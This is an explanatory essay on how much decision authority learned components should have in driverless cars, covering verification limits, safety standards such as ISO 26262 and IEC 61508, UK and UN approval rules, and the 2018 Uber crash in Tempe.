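# When to Give an AI System Authority over Lethal Functions: Driverless Cars as the Test Case

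## The question, its terms and six tests for handing over authority

A driverless car is a road vehicle that software steers, accelerates and brakes. Engineers write part of that software as explicit rules and train the rest on data. The trained parts are called learned components. Most are neural networks, which are long calculations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs fit the examples in the data. Because a car can kill people, its builders must settle which decisions a learned component may make and which must follow fixed rules that someone has checked. Builders of aircraft and weapons face the same choice, but cars make a good test case because companies already run them without drivers on public streets, and regulators investigate the crashes.

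### From the sensors to the brakes

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), and something is lying in its lane 30 metres ahead. At that speed, the car will reach it in two seconds. The car can brake, swerve or carry on. If the object is a plastic bag, carrying on is right, and hard braking risks a collision from behind. If it is a person who has fallen, carrying on will probably kill them.

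*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which the decision passes through a chain of stages. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Perception turns the data into a list of objects, with a type, position and speed for each, and prediction forecasts where those objects will be over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses a trajectory (the car's path and speed for the next few seconds), and control converts it into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. An early mistake affects every later stage. If perception classifies the fallen person as debris, prediction will forecast no movement and the planner may choose a trajectory that continues straight ahead.

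*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, sorts these functions by how long they take. Operational functions, such as braking to avoid an emerging hazard, take milliseconds. Tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or accepting a gap in traffic, take seconds. Strategic functions, such as choosing the destination, are outside the driving task.

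People also decide where and when the car may drive. A system's operating limits, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the places, speeds and weather in which it has approval to drive. A car without approval for snow should never have to choose a braking distance on a snowy road. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), which borrows the scheme from cars for computer systems, treats these limits as an envelope that humans own. The machine has full authority inside the envelope and none outside it, though the passenger still picks the destination.

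Operating limits partly define Level 4, the level of automation at which a taxi can run with nobody at the wheel. The six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the car industry's common vocabulary. At Level 3, according to Chesterman's *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (2019), the person may look away from the road but must respond when the system requests it. A Level 4 system needs no such person. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, it drives by itself within its limits and must bring the car to a minimal risk condition if it malfunctions or is about to leave them.

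The European rules define a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk may not be minimal. A car standing in a live traffic lane is stable and stopped, yet it may be in greater danger than one that rolled on to the kerb. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous as the SAE standard uses it. A drafting proposal for United Nations rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". A stopped car may also receive remote assistance, meaning advice from a person at a distance. Under the European rules, while the car is stationary, that person may confirm a manoeuvre the system proposes, but may not drive.

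The top decision level is the part of a system whose choice of action no other automatic part can overrule, and it can differ between functions in the same vehicle. The robotaxi company Zoox (2026) describes a main system that plans trajectories and an extra collision check, with its own perception and algorithms, that determines whether a planned trajectory is safe to execute or whether to intervene. By that description, the top decision level is the planner when the car chooses a lane and the collision check when a crash is imminent. Whether "the AI" controls a Zoox car is therefore a useful question only when asked about a specific function.

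### What engineers mean by deterministic

Under deterministic control, a system follows written rules, and engineers can state and check beforehand what it will do for every input. A simplified braking rule shows why this is useful. For a car closing on an object straight ahead, the European rules define time to collision as the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds. Suppose the car must brake fully whenever time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. A car approaching a stationary object at 15 metres per second would then start braking 22.5 metres away. Slowing by 6 metres per second every second, it needs v²/2a = 225/12 = 18.75 metres to stop, so it halts with 3.75 metres to spare if the brakes act at once.

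An engineer can repeat that calculation for every speed. The trigger distance grows in proportion to speed, while the stopping distance grows with its square, and the two are equal at 18 metres per second, about 65 kilometres an hour. Above that speed, a car following the rule brakes too late. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared of braking, the limit falls to 12 metres per second. The rule is therefore a bad one, and the engineer knows exactly at which speeds it fails before any car is driven.

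Learned components are mostly repeatable, because a network with fixed weights does the same calculation each time and so gives the same output for the same input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains the exceptions. Computers round numbers, so a sum depends very slightly on the order of the additions, and parallel hardware can change that order between runs. Engineers can prevent most of this variation by fixing the order. According to a law firm's summary, Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the new UN rules bar reliance on self-modifying, real-time learning, so the weights may not change while the car drives.

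Learned components are difficult to verify because it may be impossible to write down correct behaviour and check the component against it for all inputs. For a narrow task, this can be done even with a neural network. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked on simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. A precomputed table held the right advice for every situation on a grid, but it was too big for aircraft computers, so the researchers trained small networks to reproduce it. Each network for vertical manoeuvres takes four numbers: the height difference, the two aircraft's vertical speeds and the time to closest approach. The grid for these has 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 points, few enough to check them all. In the best designs, the networks matched at least 97% of the data, and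 the researchers stored the correct answers for the remaining points in a small lookup table that the system consults first. The combination is therefore right at every grid point, but the check does not cover inputs between grid points, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge.

A car's perception system has too many possible inputs to test them all, and there is no table of right answers to check its outputs against. Even for grey pictures of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, the number of possible pictures has more than 24,000 digits. Mathematical proof can cover many inputs at once and has worked for small neural networks for aircraft, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact methods at a few thousand neurons, the units that make up a network. A proof also requires a specification of correct behaviour. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive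 Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" They argue that a set of labelled pictures cannot serve as one because it covers only the cases it contains, and dangerous cases are often rare in it.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions in electronic systems, become unusable when a component lacks a specification or engineers can't read its inner workings. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable, even if engineers can read the component's inner workings. With a specification but an unreadable component, nearly all the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification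 methods do. A neural network used for perception usually has both problems.

Partial specifications can still help. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, which can filter out some false detections. But even a complete specification can be wrong. *Spec2Weights* (2026) presents a method that certifies small networks against written specifications. Given an outdated tax schedule, the method certifies a network that computes the old tax just as readily. The toy braking rule would also be wrong if its author forgot about rain.

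A written rule can also fail because its inputs are wrong. The rule needs a distance, a speed and a finding that there is an obstacle, and in a modern car these come largely from learned perception. The car may apply the rule correctly and still hit someone. In a 2025 recall report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Zoox described how a stopped car could, in rare cases, move off while no longer detecting a person lying right beside it. A written rule against moving off next to a person would not have helped, because the car had stopped detecting the person. Mary Cummings, a former adviser to the regulator, recounts a related failure in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise attributed the crash to a model that estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of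 an ordinary bus and discarded lidar data showing where the rear really was.

### Three ways to divide the work

Developers can let a learned planner choose the trajectory alone. In the purest form, called an end-to-end system, they train one network to turn sensor data into steering. This is appealing partly because it removes the boundaries between separately developed stages. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that perception teams tend to improve detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. Prediction can also produce forecasts that the planner has no use for. Training all the parts together pushes each of them towards good driving. It also makes the learned component the top decision level for every driving function, unless the developers add something above it.

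That addition is usually a checker, a separate component that accepts or rejects a trajectory before the car follows it. If the checker rejects the trajectory, the car takes a fallback, such as braking in its lane. Judging a trajectory is easier than finding a good one, so a checker can be much simpler than the planner, and engineers may be able to verify it even if they could not verify the planner. Whether they can depends on what the checker contains. Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) states that the perception part of the company's collision system combines "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning". A checker that contains a neural network may well be worth having, but it does not put the planner under deterministic control.

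In the older arrangement, perception is learned and the planner follows written rules. Engineers can read those rules, and after a crash they can find the one that failed. But Nebot and Berrio Perez call the space of driving situations effectively unbounded and note that engineers may spend years adding rules for rare cases that human drivers handle by intuition. Engineers can work out what the planner will do with a given list of objects, but that doesn't show that the list is correct or that the planner will do the right thing in traffic.

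### Six tests

How much authority a learned component should get depends partly on whether engineers can verify it, but also on other factors. The six questions below are a working list drawn from safety standards, crash investigations and laws. Each of these sources covers some of the questions, but no official body has adopted the full set.

1. Specification: can engineers write down correct behaviour and check it for all inputs? They can for a cap on speed, and they cannot for telling a fallen person from a bag.
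2. Evidence: can the developer show that failure is rare enough? Before a company removes the driver, it should know how often its cars miss a pedestrian at night.
3. Fallback: is there a safe action when the component fails, and time to reach it? A car that loses a camera on an empty side street can stop, while one halfway through a left turn across traffic may have nowhere good to stop.
4. Independence: does a component with different weaknesses check the decision? A second collision check adds little if low sun blinds the one camera that feeds both.
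5. Comparison: does the AI do better than the alternative that is actually available? A robotaxi that brakes later than an expert driver may still brake sooner than the tired driver it replaces.
6. Answerability: can someone answer for the outcome? If the car kills a pedestrian, the family needs a person or company that a court can hold to account.

The evidence test is harder to pass than it looks. If a fatal failure happens on average once in r kilometres, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−n/r), which falls to 5% when n is about 3r. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a fatal failure to support a claim of at most one per 100 million. After each software update, it is unclear how much of the earlier distance still counts. Staged tests help, but Kusano, Beatty and colleagues concede in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated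 driving system* that the number of hazardous situations a Level 4 car might meet is potentially infinite. Under the UN rules, manufacturers must also monitor and report performance on the road after approval (UN News, 2026). Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, sets a stricter standard for weapons and would allow no generative AI in their control until its errors can be modelled and predicted.

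Cars can meet the fallback test more easily than aircraft because a car can stop. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, contrasts systems that halt outside their validated conditions with systems, such as crewed aircraft, that may have to keep working through a failure. But stopping can also be dangerous. In June 2022, in another case that Cummings describes, a Cruise car braked to a halt in the middle of a left turn because its software wrongly expected an oncoming car to turn. The oncoming car hit it, and people in both cars were hurt. Stopped cars have also blocked roads, sometimes for hours, and kept out emergency crews.

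A planner can do better by preparing for a hazard before confirming it. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive methods, which start a fallback after detecting a fault or hazard, from proactive ones, which keep several continuations open while the situation is unclear. With the object 30 metres ahead, a proactive planner would slow moderately at once, so that it could still either stop fully or drive on while perception gathered more data. The review also found that methods for physical hazards typically come with formal guarantees, whereas protection against unfamiliar objects and situations, where learned perception is weak, relies heavily on trials.

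Independence is a matter of degree. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or condition makes supposedly independent components fail together. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests running several pedestrian recognisers with different models and different training data, and treating disagreement as a warning. This catches mistakes that only one model makes, but it doesn't help with fog, which degrades the images for all of them.

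The comparison test depends heavily on what the car is compared with. The European Commission counts a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The UN benchmark, as Bennett Jones summarizes it, is a competent and careful human driver. The UN standard is probably tougher, since ordinary traffic includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. For an engineer, the relevant comparison may instead be another version of the same car with a written planner.

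Answerability is a different kind of test from the others, because making a car safer is not enough to pass it. Chesterman notes that transport law generally assumes a driver, and that most people think it wrong if nobody answers for a pedestrian's death. He separates this problem, which for cars is mainly about managing risk and assigning liability, from the moral objection to letting weapons make intentional decisions to kill. Killing is never the goal of a car's planner, so much of what the car cases show applies only partly to weapons.

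The tests can conflict. A learned planner may crash less often than a hand-coded one even though nobody can specify its behaviour, so it can pass the comparison test and fail the specification test. A checker that brakes for every doubtful object makes the car less dependent on its planner but more likely to be hit from behind. Perception is the clearest case in which one test has to give way. No one knows how to write complete rules for recognising people, so *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommends relaxing the demand for a complete specification there, which makes evidence and independence more important. Keeping a person in the driver's seat gives the law somebody to blame, but Chesterman notes that people who are not actively driving are unlikely to stay attentive enough to act as a backup in an emergency. A design that relies on them for answerability may therefore have no working fallback.

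## How safety standards and approval rules decide which tasks AI may do

Most safety standards for electronics assume that engineers can write down correct behaviour before they build anything. Engineers can't do this for perception in a driverless car, so the committees that write the standards must either keep learned components out of dangerous tasks or accept another kind of evidence that the components are safe.

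IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are standards for functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers these systems in any industry, and ISO 26262 adapts its approach to cars. Under both, engineers first list the hazards and rate each one. The rating determines how strictly they must develop the software.

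### Rating a failure to brake

ISO 26262 rates a hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how hard it would be for the driver or other people to prevent the harm. If no rating is zero, the engineer can add up the digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A hazard with a lower total is labeled QM, for quality management, and needs no special safety measures.

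If the software of a driverless taxi fails to brake in city traffic, someone may die, so severity is S3. The taxi spends well over a tenth of its driving time near people or vehicles that it may have to brake for, so exposure is E4. No driver can step in, so controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which gives the hazard a rating of ASIL D. If the same software runs in a car with an attentive driver, and at least 99% of drivers would brake in time, controllability is C1, the total is 8 and the hazard gets ASIL B. Removing the driver therefore raises the rating by two levels without any change to the code. The lower rating depends on the assumption that drivers are watching the road.

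*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) likewise assigns ASIL D to the goal of following a safe trajectory when the driver is out of the loop. For hardware, the paper takes this to allow at most 10⁻⁸ residual failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have about one such failure every 1,000 days. But the limit covers only hardware failures, such as a damaged processor. It does not cover a neural network mistaking a person for a plastic bag while the processor works correctly.

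Ghadhab and colleagues, working with BMW, also compared several illustrative designs. In one, three copies of the guidance function, each developed to ASIL B, send their results to an ASIL D voter that discards any single wrong answer. This helps if a processor breaks, but three copies of the same network would make the same mistake about the plastic bag, so the voter would accept it. Another design is more promising for AI. A main path developed only to QM proposes a comfortable trajectory, and a simpler ASIL D path calculates the range of safe ones and takes over if the proposal falls outside it. A developer could put a learned planner in the main path, because QM requires no special safety measures. However, the simpler path needs its own perception system, developed to ASIL D, so the design removes the specification problem for the planner but not for perception.

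Software failures come from design mistakes rather than wear, so software needs a specification, and the standards regulate how people develop it. Engineers trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it and to a test showing that the code meets it. A higher rating calls for more thorough methods at each step. Kemp (2018), in *Regulating the safety of autonomous vehicles using artificial intelligence*, explains that IEC 61508 relies on a structured process because neither exhaustive testing nor independent analysis of the code is practicable for complicated software. The process has to start before the code exists, so a company can't apply it to a finished product. It also has to start from written requirements, because without them nobody can tell whether a test result is right.

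### What IEC 61508 has on artificial intelligence

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and each step up allows about a tenth as many dangerous failures. Part 3 of the current edition, which dates from 2010, covers software and includes a table of design techniques with a recommendation for each level. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, the standard's guidance on AI is neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level.

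A developer who uses a technique marked "not recommended" must justify it during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. That is a real hurdle but not a ban, so *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) overstates the restriction when it describes AI as previously forbidden in industry covered by the standard. The full name of the AI entry is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it concerns only software that works out how to recover from a fault, and the committee in 2010 was probably not thinking of networks that recognise pedestrians. Part 7 of the same edition, which Analog Devices quotes, even describes AI as an efficient support for supervisory actions, whereas many car designs now use conventional software to supervise AI.

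Deleting the entry would not get a pedestrian detector approved, because the detector would still lack a specification and engineers still could not interpret its weights. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that the standard's techniques cannot handle "black box" software, whose inner workings engineers cannot analyse. He exempts older, symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic and can mostly be verified by ordinary methods. Railway engineers are also cautious. According to iTeh's *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment to their software standard, EN 50716, would acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical.

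### The grid in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO and IEC issued more detailed advice in 2024 as ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Because it is a technical report, its guidance is not binding, but Ladkin points out that courts may treat such documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

TR 5469 explains what goes wrong without a specification. In ordinary safety software, engineers match each hazard to one or more countermeasures and can test each countermeasure separately. In machine learning, the choice of training data replaces the specification. Suppose a detector misses cyclists at night and its developers add thousands of night-time pictures of cyclists. The new pictures may also change how the detector responds to pedestrians by day, so a countermeasure against one hazard can weaken another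 that already worked.

The report classifies AI along two axes. One is the class of technology:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the component under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover only part of what safety requires, but engineers can identify extra methods for the rest.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows a set of extra methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

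TR 5469 assigns a class to each component, so a single system can contain components of different classes. The software library that does a neural network's arithmetic can be Class I while the trained model that runs on it is Class II or III. A component that learns from data can still be Class I if engineers can check what it learned. For example, a short formula with two or three fitted numbers that estimates tyre grip from wheel slip might qualify.

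The scheme's other axis is the level of use. At A1, the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically. At A2, it is part of such a system but cannot make decisions automatically, for example because it only runs diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 make the same distinction for AI used only during development. At C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two thoroughly enough. From A1 to C, the AI may learn only during development.

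TR 5469 does not place car functions in this grid, but its definitions suggest the following positions.

| Car function | Level of use | Likely class | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising pedestrians for emergency braking | A1 | II at best | Existing standards plus extra methods |
| Flagging camera images unlike the training data | A2 | II | The same, with more care if safety depends heavily on the warning |
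| Planning the trajectory under a separate checker | C | II or III | Extra methods for Class II; no known sufficient set for Class III |
| Answering passengers' spoken questions | D | Any | Existing standards, as long as the separation holds |

Assessors could disagree about the class of a pedestrian detector. TR 5469 notes how hard it is to define every case of a pedestrian, such as a person in a wheelchair. Standards for industrial sensors, however, already break person detection down into measurable parts, such as the number of pixels or samples that must return a value within a set tolerance. These standards specify what the sensor must measure, but they don't fully define what counts as a person.

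A planner under a checker is at level C, even though the checker makes the final decision, because the planner determines how often the car needs the checker. Suppose the planner produces a dangerous trajectory once in 1,000 hours and the checker misses one dangerous trajectory in 10,000. If they fail independently, a dangerous trajectory gets through once every 10 million hours. If an update makes the planner ten times worse, one gets through every million hours, even though the checker hasn't changed. Adding a checker therefore does not move a planner to level D, and a Class III planner at level C still has no accepted route. An end-to-end system with nothing checking it is in a worse position, at A1 and probably in Class III.

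For designs that do need protection, TR 5469 describes conventional back-up functions, monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, and supervisors that restrict the AI to a safe range. Each has drawbacks. If the range is too tight, the AI merely imitates the limiter, which leaves little reason to use AI. If the supervisor steps in too late, the car's momentum still carries it into danger. The toy braking rule that triggers 1.5 seconds before a collision brakes too late at speeds above 18 metres per second.

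Ladkin objects that TR 5469 describes AI as a store of knowledge that software consults to produce something like a prediction, a description that does not fit adaptive control. In NASA's modified F-15, for example, a neural network helped to steer the aircraft, and each command changed what the sensors measured next. A car's planner has the same kind of feedback. The objection has some merit, though Ladkin acknowledges that the report gives prediction as only one example of an output. The report also discusses supervisors for systems whose state takes time to respond, so its practical advice is more relevant to cars than its general description of AI suggests.

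### The successors

A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Part 1 covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI used to develop or verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Engineers are meant to use it together with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 contains guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI, and Part 3 contains examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* records that Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

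The new edition of IEC 61508 relies on this specification. Voting on Part 1 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) closed on 13 November 2026, but it has not yet been published. In June, IEC registered the final text of Part 3, which covers software, for formal approval. In the draft that BSI released for comment, Part 1 applies directly to Class I software and applies to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, the draft only notes that developers can apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs the software.

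Unlike in 2010, a learned component in Class II will have a recognised route at any integrity level if its developer can meet the extra requirements. The developer will still need a specification. BSI lists specified software safety functions among the requirements of the new Part 3, and IEC's 2025 draft keeps a software safety requirements specification as a step in development. A developer can specify what a pedestrian detector must achieve, such as a maximum rate of missed people, without being able to specify how to tell a person from a bag. Much will depend on how far assessors accept a specification of what the detector must achieve in place of one that says how it must do so.

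### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. But a detector may work as its developers built it and still kill a wheelchair user it fails to detect because its training data contained too few wheelchairs. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of hazard under the term "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a function's own limitations or from foreseeable misuse.

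ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. If developers know that wheelchairs cause missed detections, they can add data, add a sensor or tighten the operating limits, and then test the result. They can't write tests for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, so they have to search for them with varied road driving and simulation, then argue that any they haven't found are rare enough. The standard therefore allows the list of scenarios to be incomplete, which is a large concession compared with tracing every requirement to a test.

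ISO (2024) followed with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. It connects the two car standards by treating both faults and limitations as possible causes of an AI error, and adds work specific to learned components, such as setting safety requirements for the data. TR 5469 describes examples of such work, such as checking that the data contain every hazardous scenario the developers identified, that each scenario appears in all its reasonable variations, that there are enough varied examples of each, and that the component's outputs stay stable under small changes. For the wheelchair, developers would need pictures of manual and electric chairs from the front and side, in rain and at night, and partly hidden behind parked cars. They would also need to check whether nearly all the pictures came from one kind of place,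 such as hospital car parks.

### What approval requires

Complying with these standards doesn't by itself allow a company to run a driverless car on the road. The company needs legal approval, and the newest laws focus on how the car drives.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows ministers to authorise a vehicle that can travel autonomously to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. As of June 2025, the Department for Transport planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

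The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. British courts already apply almost the same standard to people, who commit careless driving if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The court assesses the driving and need not know how the driver's brain produced it. The Act takes a similar approach to machines. It does not require deterministic control of braking or any other function, so a company may seek authorisation for an end-to-end system if it can show that the system is safe enough.

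The new UN regulation on automated driving systems is more detailed but also leaves the choice of design to the manufacturer. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. Such regulations take effect at least six months after governments are notified, so this one could not bind manufacturers before about the end of 2026. The regulation requires manufacturers to show that they manage safety properly, present a safety case, pass track and road tests, and report on performance afterwards. The ban on learning in real time, mentioned earlier, is the closest it comes to a design rule, but the ban doesn't limit which decisions a network may make.

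An approval rule can use a formula to define the required behaviour without requiring the software to contain one. When another car cuts in ahead, UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, requires the system to avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared removes a closing speed v over a distance of v²/12, which the car would otherwise cover in v/12 seconds. The remaining 0.35 seconds allows for delay. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, the system must therefore avoid a collision whenever it has more than 1.35 seconds. An inspector can test this on a track regardless of whether the braking decision comes from a written rule or a trained network, but can test only some of the possible speeds, angles and road conditions.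 With a written rule, engineers can calculate what the system would do in the other cases, provided its inputs are correct.

### Arguing without a specification

Critics can object that functional safety standards exclude useful systems just because nobody can specify them. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* presents examples under IEC 61508 in which AI might support clean energy and sustainable cities, and argues that new European law could make them possible. In cars the potential loss is larger. Kemp reports about 1,800 fatal road accidents a year in the UK, with drivers responsible for more than 80% of fatal and serious accidents. If a learned system could prevent many of these, keeping it off the road because a document is missing would lead to avoidable deaths.

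Kemp himself draws the opposite conclusion. Engineers can validate railway signalling because its rules are plain logic, such as "if these two stretches of track are occupied, that signal must be red". They have no such rules for distinguishing a child from a newspaper blowing in the wind. He adds that regulators require the software in service to be identical to the validated version, which formally excludes systems that keep learning. Freezing the weights solves that problem, as Kemp recognises, but engineers still lack a specification to validate the software against. In 2018 he thought it optimistic to expect an agreed method for validating such software much before 2030, unless regulators accepted very different levels of risk from those in other transport.

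A developer can use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. TR 5469 suggests bringing together the acceptance criteria for an AI system in an assurance case, which is the same idea. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case. For a pedestrian detector, the main claim might be that it misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 at night within its operating limits. About 30,000 independent night-time encounters without a miss would support that claim with 95% confidence. The developer would add evidence that the test scenes resemble real streets, that a second sensor catches some misses, and that the company will notice if performance drops. Later, crash statistics from a working fleet can strengthen or weaken the argument.

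This reply shows that a missing specification need not end the discussion, but it doesn't show that any particular argument is sound. Ladkin calls the verification of machine learning in safety-critical systems an open question and notes that statistical evaluation of safety software remains controversial. The 30,000 encounters are much weaker evidence if most of them took place on the same ten streets. UL 4600 covers what a developer should argue but gives little guidance on how to argue it, and its 2019 draft included a warning that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. Someone also has to be able to find the weak points in an argument. Kemp compared this job with that of Britain's aviation and rail regulators, which had 930 and 290 employees, and judged the software in a driverless car to be perhaps a hundred times more complicated than an autopilot.

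A safety case can combine statistical evidence with calculations that cover every input. An assessor has good reason to insist on such a calculation for a speed cap, or for the distance at which the car must start braking for an object it has already detected.

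## Uber in Tempe, 2018: the emergency brake that was switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, about 107 metres away, but the software planned no braking for her until 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car was a Volvo XC90 with a factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber switched off whenever its own driving system was in control.

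*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report on the crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents but does not assign blame. The road was dry and had working streetlights, and Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

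### The last six seconds

The table follows the timeline in the final report, with speeds converted to metres per second, and every row refers to the same woman walking across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (m/s) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 19.9 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 20.0 | Vehicle | Standing still |
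| 3.9 | 20.0 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car's lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 20.0 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 19.9 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 19.9 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 19.6 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 19.3 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
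| 0.2 | 18.1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car slowed a little towards the end because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, explains how the software predicted where objects would go. The software used an object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, so it treated Herzberg as a new object after each change. When two classifications in a row agreed, the software could predict her movement again, but it then assumed that she was travelling parallel to the car.

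The loss of her tracking history did the most harm 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software treated her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane. It planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks. But according to the final report, it could also classify people elsewhere as pedestrians, though it did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. It could therefore predict a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian and measured their speed.

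Her positions alone were enough to predict the collision. She was about 3 metres from the median 5.6 seconds before impact, and about 6 metres from it at 3.9 seconds, when she had just entered the left lane. She was therefore moving at roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that pace she would cross the 4.1-metre lane in another 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. The system recorded her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds.

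### Two decisions about the brakes

Volvo's factory system, City Safety, warns of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. It worked normally when a person drove the car and shut down when Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for the shutdown. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also could not choose which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. So nobody had settled which system had final authority over braking, and Uber avoided the question by leaving only its own software connected.

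The NTSB accepted that Uber was responding to a technical problem, but concluded that it had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had made its system compatible with Volvo's by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would have priority in which circumstances.

Uber also limited how its own software could brake in an emergency. The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. It then held back the braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this second began. After the second,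 the car braked up to the two limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

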